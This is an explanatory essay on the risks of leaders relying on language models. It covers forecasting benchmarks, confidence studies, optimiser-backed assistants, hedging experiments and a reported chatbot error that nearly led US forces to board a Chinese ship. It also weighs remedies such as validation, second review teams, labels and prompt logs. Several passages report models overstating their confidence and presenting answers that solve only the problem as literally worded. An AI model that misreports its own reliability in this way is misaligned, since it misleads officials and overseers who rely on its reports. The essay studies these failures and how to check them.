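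A stated probability is useful to a leader only if it comes from a good forecaster. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A year earlier, the bots had trailed by 20 points.

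A minister with a chatbot does not have that team of bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that the strongest AI forecasters are usually specialised systems with extra software built around a language model. He estimates that ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026, so this objection may soon no longer apply.

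The kind of question matters more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, but some ForecastBench questions come with a market price that a forecaster can copy. *The copier line*, a critique of those scores, calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A model asked how many beds one province will need in March would have no market price to copy.

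Leaders mostly want to know what will happen if they do something, which forecasters call a conditional question. Alexander reports that the institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best human forecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose the record contains 100 past outbreaks, and governments mostly closed schools in the severe ones.

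| Outbreak | Hospitals overwhelmed, schools closed | Hospitals overwhelmed, schools open |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 of 40 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Mild | 1 of 10 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All | 21 of 50 (42%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

A forecaster who knows only the bottom row will say that hospitals are more likely to be overwhelmed if schools close, and over many outbreaks that forecast will be accurate. But in both kinds of outbreak, hospitals were less likely to be overwhelmed when schools closed. The minister wanted to know the effect of closing schools, and the forecast partly reflects the circumstances in which other governments decided whether to close them.

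A language model can explain this trap. It could also avoid the trap by forecasting each combination of circumstances separately, which would be tedious for people but easy for software. Alexander says that at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. Researchers can't rerun history to check such forecasts, so the institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

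### How well a language model judges its own answers

Analysts also warn leaders when a particular answer is doubtful. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do the same. Fifteen models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and gave a probability that each answer was right. The benchmark used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, so someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. A person who guessed among four options and said 25% each time would average 0.1875.

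The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the fifteen models did worse than the honest guesser. The models date from early 2026 or before, and one volunteer is a weak baseline for human performance. Still, the best models admitted ignorance when they should have. They tended to give 25% when asked about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. But the researchers had asked for a probability and explained that 25 meant a random guess, which a minister asking a question would not do.

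Newer models are better calibrated on some tasks and badly calibrated on others. Three studies from the second half of 2026 tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) had it pick out fake photographs of faces. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) had it answer questions as an agent. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked it to list open mathematical conjectures it had at least an even chance of settling, and then to try to settle them.

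| Task | Average stated confidence minus share right |
|---|---|
| Detecting AI-generated portraits | 0.1 percentage points |
| Answering questions as an agent | about 16 points |
| Settling open conjectures | about 51 points |

The conjectures are the hardest case and the least like ordinary use. The model estimated its chance of solving each of the 87 valid problems at 61.7% on average, but it solved only nine (10.3%). It had chosen problems that it rated as solvable, so its worst overestimates were probably concentrated in the list. A ministry would be selecting questions in the same way if it let a language model answer those with high confidence ratings and sent the rest to officials.

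The confidence scores were still useful for ranking. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70. An official short of time could use such scores to decide which answers to check first, while ignoring the actual percentages. But ranking can also fail. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a single task, and for five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers.

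Training explains part of the problem. That paper cites Xie and colleagues, who found that models trained to predict text tend towards calibrated confidence, but that later training to maximise a reward makes them overconfident. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews related findings, including one by Jackson and colleagues that language models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. Both conditions would apply to a minister querying a model in the first week of an epidemic.

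### A language model that runs the simulation

One remedy is to get the number from a conventional simulation or an optimiser, a program that searches for the best plan under given limits, instead of from the language model. In a hybrid system, like the one for the Hormuz closure, the language model runs the simulation or optimiser and then explains the result.

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes OptiGuide, which Microsoft built for the planners who send servers to its data centres. An optimiser produced a new plan every hour, but planners often couldn't tell why it had made a particular choice. Answering one what-if question took more than three operators and an engineer on call.

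Li and colleagues illustrate the system with a coffee company that buys beans from three suppliers, roasts them at two sites and sells them in three shops. A planner asks what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship to roastery 2. The software adds worked examples to the question and passes both to the language model, which writes a line of code setting that shipment to zero. A safeguard checks the code and sends it back if it fails. The optimiser then finds the cheapest plan under the new rule, and the language model turns the output into a plain English explanation of how the plan and its cost have changed.

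The arithmetic is therefore as good as the optimiser's, and a planner can test ten suppliers in an afternoon without an engineer's help. This is sensitivity analysis, but it covers only the things the planner thinks to vary. Users can also choose to see the intermediate steps, which a specialist can check.

The weak point is the translation of a leader's question into code. Li and colleagues give the example of a planner who asks whether a shipment can arrive "fifteen days earlier", which could mean earlier than today, than the planned date or than the deadline. An engineer would probably have asked which. Li and colleagues also saw the language model write code that ran smoothly but was completely wrong, for instance because a name did not match. If the code bans shipments from "Supplier 1" but the supplier is listed in the data as "supplier1", the optimiser may find nothing to ban and return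 the old plan. The planner would then read that losing the supplier would cost nothing.

Using GPT-4, OptiGuide passed 93% of its tests when given ten worked examples that resembled the question, at most 84% when the examples did not resemble it, and 59% with no examples. Current models would do much better. But a model that writes better code still has to guess what an ambiguous question means unless it asks for clarification, and users are likely to ask broader questions as the systems improve. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) already includes the question of how a company should reroute its products under new tariffs.

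GenWar, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), does something similar for war games. It lets users run AFSIM, a detailed simulation of military operations, through a language model. NextGen Defense describes it as a "translator" that turns simple instructions into the inputs AFSIM needs, and reports that the team is adapting it for classified networks. According to APL's *GenWar Sim*, "even novice users" can explore many courses of action, and the simulation's physics determines the results.

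A commander might type that forty enemy aircraft attack an air base, but a simulation of that attack also needs speeds, altitudes, radar ranges and the reliability of each missile, which somebody or something has to supply. If the reliability figure is one of the optimistic goals that Kahn and Mann complained about, running the simulation a thousand times will not reveal the error. APL advertises "traceable" modelling, so a specialist might be able to find the figure afterwards, but a novice would not know to look for it.

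These hybrids do several of the analyst's jobs, including setting up the run, varying the inputs on request and putting the output into words. But the leader doesn't see the choice between two readings of the question or the assumptions that nobody mentioned. The leader also loses the conversation in which an engineer might have said that the optimiser was the wrong tool.

### Do people heed a model that says it is unsure?

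A warning also has to change what the reader does. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were right half the time. For some, half the answers began with a hedge, either personal ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
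|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with personal hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Personal hedges reduced over-trust and recovered most of the accuracy that people lost by having the AI. The effect of impersonal hedges was too small to distinguish from chance. This is encouraging for anyone who wants language models to do an analyst's job, since changing a few words is easy.

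Unlike an analyst's warnings, however, the hedges gave no clue to which answers were wrong, because Kim and colleagues placed them at random. Participants who saw personal hedges were about as accurate on answers without them (73.6%) as on answers with them (75.7%). The hedges seem to have made people warier of the AI in general, which helped because the AI was wrong half the time. If a model were right 96% of the time and a general warning led users to reject one answer in ten at random, they would reject 24 right answers for every wrong one.

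People who saw personal hedges were also less willing to use the system again, averaging 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges. A developer that adds such hedges to its product may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

More detailed warnings have not clearly worked better. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people similar medical questions and showed the model's uncertainty for the whole answer, for each step of its reasoning, or for each word. None of the three reliably improved accuracy. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the model more, and scores for each step made them check less themselves, perhaps because the display made it look as if someone had already checked.

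People learn to distrust a bad adviser only if they find out when it was wrong. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted to the quality of an AI adviser when they were told the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A minister who closes schools finds out within weeks whether the hospitals coped, but never what would have happened if the schools had stayed open.

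### Why uneven failures are hard to warn about

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models that can solve hard problems may still fail easy ones. People don't usually judge one another with this in mind. If an economist can solve a hard equation, nobody checks whether the economist can count. The paper tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the question.

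These figures overstate how often the models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one model in a test panel got wrong. The gap between the two scores is still a problem for a leader. If each answer is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, a briefing that depends on twenty answers will be error-free only about 54% of the time.

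An analyst usually warns a leader about the conditions under which a model fails. A minister doesn't need to understand the mathematics to remember that the doubling formula works only early in an epidemic. When failures are scattered, there is no such condition to remember. The most anyone can say is that about three answers in a hundred are wrong. That warning applies equally to every answer, so it gives users no reason to doubt a particular one, and they soon learn to ignore it.

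Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test. An official could therefore tell a minister to have someone check anything the model read from a chart or photograph, but no equally simple rule covers the other errors.

A leader can also check for errors by asking the same question several times, which takes little effort. Given repeated tries, the top five models could solve every family of questions in Kelly and colleagues' test, so most of their errors would show up as disagreement between answers. The check looks less reliable on harder work. *EarthRecord* (2026) put 226 questions about satellite images to several models three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time on 193, right once or twice on 13, and never right on 20. A user who treated disagreement as a warning would have caught the 13, and perhaps some of the 20 if the wrong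 answers differed. If the model gave the same wrong answer each time, the repetition would have made that answer seem confirmed.

### System cards as written caveats

Developers already publish long documents about the limits of their models. A system card describes how the developer tested a model before release, and usually covers benchmark scores, dangerous capabilities and undesirable behaviour. The idea goes back to a 2019 proposal by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues for "model cards", which would state what a model was and was not for, and how well it worked under different conditions.

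Developers can be candid about a model's weaknesses in its system card. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, published with the system card, showed that the model was well calibrated on a standard exam before its final training and noticeably less so afterwards. A careful reader would have known to discount the model's stated confidence.

But a developer writes the card before the leader asks anything. The card covers the product, whereas the validation statements that GAO wanted would cover a particular use. Even if a card had reported all three calibration gaps for GPT-5.6 Sol (zero, 16 and 51 points), a minister asking about hospital beds would still not know which one applied, because the question is not like one about a portrait or a conjecture.

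The software around a model also affects its results. In OptiGuide, GPT-4's results ranged from 59% to 93% depending on the examples it received. A planner could not have predicted the figure from documents about GPT-4 alone. Someone would have had to test the whole system on the planners' own questions.

A ministry could test the model on 200 past questions whose answers are now known, and count the errors. If ten answers were wrong, the error rate on questions of that kind would probably lie between 3% and 9%. Most leaders know less than that about how often their human advisers are wrong. The test would have to exclude questions whose answers the model could have seen in its training data or looked up, and it would reveal little about the model's accuracy on a new virus. An analyst would have no track record on the new virus either, but could explain how the question differs from the tested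 ones. A language model can often do that too, if it knows enough about the minister's situation.

### What better calibration would not supply

A language model can be perfectly calibrated and still badly misinform a leader. If 80 of 100 provinces that look alike on paper will cope with an epidemic, a model that gives each an 80% chance is perfectly calibrated. But suppose nurses are about to strike in 20 of the provinces, and only 20% of those will cope, compared with 95% of the others. A minister in one of those 20 who doesn't mention the strike to the model will get an answer of 80% when the true chance is 20%.

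Much of this is a limitation of current products. A system connected to the ministry's records might find the strike ballot, and a model trained to ask questions might ask about staffing. Both would still miss what nobody had written down, such as a hospital director's remark to an official that half the new beds had no ventilators. An analyst who works in the building may hear that remark, though many wouldn't. A leader can also leave something out on purpose, and colleagues are more likely than a chatbot to know about it.

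Whether a model refuses a bad question depends more on its training. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark which found that training models to reason could make them less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Khaitan and colleagues' model produced eleven answers to problems that were open when it made its forecasts, but two of them worked only because the wording left out a condition. Those two were correct for the problem as written but did not solve the one the original mathematicians had posed. RAND's analyst, by contrast, looked past the wording of the Air Force's question about bases to the problem behind it.

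Developers could train models to object more often, and some leading models already challenge false premises. Users could still easily avoid the objections. A minister who dislikes an objection can reword the question or open a rival product, as South Korean politicians showed when they drew conflicting answers from Gemini. Leaders have also dismissed officials who objected, so the difference is one of degree, but dismissing an official takes longer and other people see it happen.

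Even if a model's stated confidence were always accurate, accountability would remain a problem. An analyst who signs a forecast can lose a job or a reputation over it. That risk is a reason to mention the strike before anyone asks, though it can also keep an analyst quiet. A language model has no job or reputation to lose, which makes it attractively independent but also removes that reason to volunteer a warning. Governments could hold the developer or a named official responsible for the model's advice, but that person would not have written the advice and might never have seen it.

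Suppose an inquiry later wanted to know why the minister had planned for the slower epidemic. It could read the log, and perhaps put the question again to the same version of the model if the developer had kept it. The model would write a new explanation, which might not match whatever had produced the first answer. By contrast, the Imperial College modeller who gave evidence to the Covid inquiry could describe what his group had believed in February 2020 and how long it had waited for the committee to agree.

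## Would putting an analyst back between leader and language model restore the check?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because they believed it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The false belief came from a chatbot that an intelligence analyst, not a commander, had queried. The obvious remedy for disintermediation, putting an analyst between leader and model, was therefore already in place.

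*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the sequence of events. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

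CNN relied on four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The reporters could not find out what the ship was really carrying. According to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, they also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but nobody knows how China would have reacted.

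The analyst made the chatbot's answer more dangerous by sending it to commanders in the format analysts use for their own work. The KGB's London station did something similar when it sent Moscow a newspaper story as a top-priority cable.

The people who stopped the operation were also intermediaries, but unlike the analyst, they went back to the evidence and had enough authority for others to act on what they found. The case therefore supports independent review over relying on one analyst who uses the same tool as everyone else. It is weaker evidence that such review works reliably. The closer look came very late, and nobody has explained publicly whether it was routine or lucky. If nobody had caught the error, it would have become known in a very different way, or perhaps not at all. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's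 sources also described comparable earlier errors and a lack of joint guidelines for catching them.

### Why the analyst may not know the tool's limits

An analyst who ran an epidemic model in 2020 could open the code, find the doubling time and change it. An analyst with a chatbot usually can't do anything comparable, because somebody else built the language model and nobody can fully trace how it inferred a weapons programme from a manifest, even by asking it to explain. On MacKenzie's curve, this analyst is closer to the air force planner than to the engineer who watched the missiles miss.

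The analyst can still check the answer against the evidence, as the officials did in the end. But that takes much of the time the chatbot was supposed to save, and an analyst with a dozen more reports to finish may skip it.

A chatbot can also influence the analyst's thinking before there is an answer to check. Suppose an analyst asks what a crate of high-strength metal tubes might be for, and the chatbot lists centrifuges, which can enrich uranium, first. The analyst's next five questions may all be about centrifuges. Even if each answer is accurate and a reviewer checking the report sentence by sentence finds nothing to correct, the report could still be badly wrong because the analyst never asked about bicycle frames or oil drilling.

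Researchers at the Wharton business school found in January 2026 that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. According to Defense One (2026), they relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". The same article quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches they need to spot rare exceptions. This warning is plausible but is not a measured result, and some hunches should be discouraged.

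Relying on chatbots may also weaken analysts' skills over time. Junior analysts learn partly by having a senior colleague criticize their drafts in detail. If a chatbot writes the draft, the junior analyst has less reasoning to defend, and the senior one learns less about how the junior thinks. The people who found the error in the ship report presumably learned their work before chatbots could do it. It's too early to know whether their successors will be as good.

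Ignorance of the general danger was probably not the problem. Months before the incident, Nicholas Clark, a statistician who had served as an intelligence officer with Special Operations Command units, published a commentary on AI, *The Dangers of Overreliance* (2025), in the US Military Academy's counterterrorism journal. It even explained how a language model breaks up words. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, also appears in AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), published in May. But as RAND's lecturers had found with combat models, someone can accept a general warning and still not know which number to doubt.

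### The case against restoring the analyst

Checking takes time, and a leader may not have it. Sherman Kent, one of the founders of American intelligence analysis, thought that analysis was useless if it arrived too late, according to an opinion article on analytic standards in The Cipher Brief. Analysts also have far too much material to check. By 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was taking in 70,000 new data points a second, or about six billion a day. If analysts reviewed only one in a million, they would still have about 6,000 to review every day.

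Delay matters less for some decisions than for others. A cargo ship travelling at 14 knots covers 84 nautical miles in six hours, and the US Navy could have boarded it after that delay almost as easily as before. Six hours would be far too long for a crew deciding whether an approaching aircraft is hostile.

An analyst who stands between a leader and a model also controls what the leader hears. The London station kept its officers' doubts from Moscow, and Feith's staff showed different slides to different audiences. A leader with direct access can use the language model to check on the analysts, much as Ben Heineman used his company's data to question his managers. The leader would lose that check if every question had to go through an official.

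The most serious objection is that the analyst may make the answers worse. In October 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better alone, adding a person tended to lower performance. The losses were in decision tasks, the kind a leader faces.

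The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so hardly any involved a modern chatbot. Current models are more accurate, which should make the problem worse. Suppose an analyst corrects half of a model's wrong answers but also wrongly overrules 3% of its right ones. If the model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, the analyst corrects 50 and spoils 27, leaving 923 right. If the model gets 990 right, the same analyst corrects five and spoils about 30, leaving 965, which is fewer than the model got right alone.

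Later results suggest that a better procedure can avoid much of this loss. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases. The clinician and an AI system each gave an opinion, and the system then wrote a comparison of the two, noting where they disagreed. Clinicians who worked this way scored 82% or 85%, depending on who gave an opinion first, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not reliably different from the scores of the two groups that used it, so there was no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI's own performance.

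These comparisons favour the AI because an expert had already written down the relevant facts of each case. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues tested what happens without that help. Given the full text of a medical scenario, language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When 1,298 members of the British public described the same scenarios to the models in their own words, the participants identified a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, no better than people without the models. Some left out important details, and some ignored a correct suggestion.

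A minister asking about an epidemic is more like a member of the public in that study than like the researchers who wrote the scenarios. An analyst may therefore add more by helping the minister ask the question than by changing the answer. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones are better at asking for missing details, so the gap may have narrowed.

Holding back an answer is also different from overruling it. The officials in the ship case stopped an operation without substituting their own estimate of the cargo. If reviewers could only delay answers, the analyst in the example above would hold back 35 of the better model's 1,000 answers, five of them wrong. Six needless delays for every error caught would be too many for routine correspondence, but well worth accepting when the decision is whether to board a Chinese ship.

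### Which of the analyst's tasks each remedy restores

Most proposed remedies would restore only part of what an analyst does. The table shows which part each remedy would restore and how much it has been tested.

| Arrangement | Task it would restore | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Independent validation | Choosing a suitable model and knowing its limits | Long practice in banks, with conventional models |
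| A second team that asks the question again | Rejecting a wrong result | Trials in medicine and a mixed history in intelligence |
| Intelligence standards and labels | Reporting the limits | One small, discouraging experiment on a standard technique |
| Prompt records with a named owner | Framing the question and answering for it later | Laboratory evidence on accountability, but the full procedure is only a proposal |
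| Developer staff on call | Explaining how the language model fails | In commercial use, with no test of its effect on over-trust |

### Validation, as banks do it

The Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance gives the most developed version of independent validation. Validators normally assess a model before its first use. A bank that urgently needs a model can use it before that assessment, but should tell users about its limitations and consider restricting how they use it. Staff then compare the model's outputs with what happened, and keep doing so as conditions change.

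A government could copy much of this by having a unit outside the minister's office test a chatbot on past questions and repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model. But thousands of loans fall due every year, so a bank soon learns whether its model predicted defaults correctly, whereas a health ministry might see one new epidemic in a decade.

The guidance is also less strict than its reputation suggests. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but they may do so if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative AI. It acknowledges that a supplier may refuse to reveal the code, data or method behind its product, a difficulty that any government buying a chatbot would also face.

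Other supervisors have begun to fill the gap. In September 2026 the umbrella group for state bank regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). That month Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners did not need to wait for new federal rules. The OCC has since given its examiners a framework for banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) extends model risk management to these systems and has sections on human control, auditability and independent challenge. All of this is too recent to have produced results.

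Validation can fail with ordinary models too. In January 2012, nine months after regulators issued the guidance that the 2026 text replaced, JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new way of measuring risk for a trading office in London. A spreadsheet used in the calculation divided by the sum of two numbers when its designer had intended their average. Since the sum is twice the average, this halved the result and made the trades look safer. The bank's own inquiry found some evidence that the reviewers had rushed because of pressure from the traders. The spreadsheet error was only one cause of the office's loss of about $6 billion that year. The reviewers were formally independent, but they also needed enough time and standing to say no to the traders.

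### A second team

Asking another team to redo the analysis from scratch is the remedy closest to what worked in the ship case. Whether it helps depends mostly on how independent the teams are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reports contain a serious error and the first analyst catches 30. If a second analyst also catches 60% of the remaining 20, eight get through. But if the second analyst uses the same chatbot, reads the same summary and overlooks the same things, all 20 get through with both analysts' approval.

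Experiments with flight simulations support this concern. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone, both using an automated aid that sometimes failed. The crews were just as likely to miss a problem that the aid had missed, and just as likely to follow the aid when it was wrong. Training people specifically about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss problems the aid had missed. The participants, however, were students, and the aids were simple.

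A better second team would start from the raw evidence, write its own question and use a different language model or none. It would see the first team's answer only after reaching its own. In the study by Everett and colleagues, clinicians did some of this when they gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

The strongest evidence on how to divide such work comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported a trial with about 106,000 women in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, in which an AI system scored scans for risk. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists working this way found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings than under the usual procedure. A government could likewise reserve its second team for answers that might lead to a boarding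 or a lockdown. But someone would have to decide in advance which answers those were. It may also take years to learn whether a forecast was right, whereas a biopsy soon shows which radiologist was.

Intelligence agencies have tried second teams, with worse results. In 1976 the director of the CIA, George H. W. Bush, approved an exercise in which outside panels re-examined the evidence on Soviet forces. The panel on Soviet strategy, known as Team B, was independent of the CIA's analysts, but most of its members already thought that the agency underestimated the threat. Team B suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984. The actual number was less than half that. A leader who dislikes an answer and can choose who asks the question again can easily get a conflicting one, like the politicians' duelling answers from Gemini but seemingly more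 credible.

### Tradecraft and labels

American intelligence analysts work under written standards that the agencies adopted after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. Analysts must describe their sources and the reliability of those sources, express uncertainty, and consider alternative explanations. The Cipher Brief article proposes extending these standards so that analysts also record their prompts and their reasons for choosing a particular language model. A separate standard on citations already covers commercial services that use AI, according to Federal News Network.

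The intelligence agencies' directive on AI, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2025), goes further. Staff remain accountable for conclusions they reach with AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject what it recommends. Agencies must audit their systems and list their models in a central register. They must also tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. If the ship report had carried such a mark, a commander might have asked for the manifest before anyone took off.

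It isn't clear that the directive applied to the ship report, because the directive covers the intelligence community and Special Operations Command is a military command. Agencies can also leave out the label for operational or security reasons. Most of the directive does not apply to free public chatbots that an agency has not modified, as long as staff use them lawfully. Putting classified intercepts into one would presumably break that condition, but a minister's or an ambassador's unclassified question might not. The exemption therefore covers the kind of casual use that leaders have described in public.

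Labels may also lose their effect as AI spreads. If nearly every report carries a watermark, the watermark no longer helps a reader decide which reports to check. It would be more useful to label what the AI did, since formatting a finished report is very different from identifying a cargo.

Standards can also become a ritual, as The Cipher Brief article itself warns. One standard technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst lists possible explanations and scores each piece of evidence against all of them. The article argues that AI can now do this on a large scale, which could save hours of work. But the technique has done poorly when tested. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel reported an experiment with 50 intelligence analysts, some of whom were supposed to use it. Those analysts did not follow all the steps, the evidence that it reduced bias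 was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. An experiment with 50 analysts and one task can't settle whether the technique works, but it isn't clear that using AI to do it faster would improve analysis.

### Records and a named owner

The most detailed proposal for politicians and their staff comes from AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group. In its June 2026 guidelines, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh object that officials are often told to check a chatbot's output but not what to look for. Checking the facts is not enough, because an accurate answer can still steer the reader.

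In their example, a transport official asks a chatbot for the best way to reduce traffic congestion. The chatbot interprets "best" as "most efficient" and recommends charging drivers. When asked how to cut congestion while limiting costs for low-income commuters, it recommends more public transport. Both answers are defensible, but a minister who saw only the first would not know that it depended on a political choice implicit in the wording of the question.

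Helming and Marsh's procedure starts by naming one person, the owner, as responsible for how the team uses the chatbot, and another as the checker. In the example, the owner writes down who is affected and what the trade-offs are before opening the chatbot, so that the checker can later see what changed. The owner varies the prompts, consults other sources and people, and keeps a short record of what they accepted or rejected and why. If the record doesn't show that anyone seriously challenged the chatbot, the checker can send the work back. Helming and Marsh also tell teams to treat similar answers from several chatbot users as a sign of shared influence, not of agreement.

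This would restore more of the analyst's work than the other remedies would. It would bring back the framing of the question, which validation and labels barely address. Nobody has yet tested the whole procedure, and the officials in the example are fictional, but there is some evidence for one part of it. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick told some participants that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and those participants showed less automation bias than others did. Being answerable for the result seems to make people check more, at least in a laboratory where they have time to.

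A log of the prompts is useful even without the rest of the procedure. In the ship case, a reviewer could have used it to see when nuclear components were first mentioned and whether that detail came from an intercept, a public source or the chatbot alone. But a leader who knows that others will read the questions may stop asking naive ones, which are often the ones worth asking, or may move to a private phone.

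The entire procedure assumes that an official uses the chatbot and a superior checks the work. If the user is a president or prime minister, the checker is a subordinate who has to tell the boss to do it again. The dispute over White House records suggests that even keeping the log can be hard to enforce.

### Developer staff on call

A government could also let leaders or their staff call someone at the language model's developer. This would come closest to giving them a producer's doubts in MacKenzie's sense. A developer's engineer may know, before any customer notices, that a model reads charts badly or that its stated confidence rose after the last update. The planners who used Microsoft's optimiser once had an engineer on call for much the same reason.

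The engineer would know little about hospital beds or Chinese cargo, would have a reason to defend their employer's product, and might need to see secret questions to answer them. Some governments will also object to giving a developer any continuing role. According to *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026), the Pentagon cancelled its contract with Anthropic and turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

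In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld that designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A month earlier a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

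Most people who know a model well enough to explain its failures work for the company that can change it, so a government that wants their knowledge has to decide how much influence to give that company. It could keep a fixed copy of the model and let the developer's staff answer questions about it but not alter it. That would protect the government from unannounced changes, but it would also delay corrections, which can be deadly. In Dhahran, new Patriot software arrived the day after a missile killed soldiers there.
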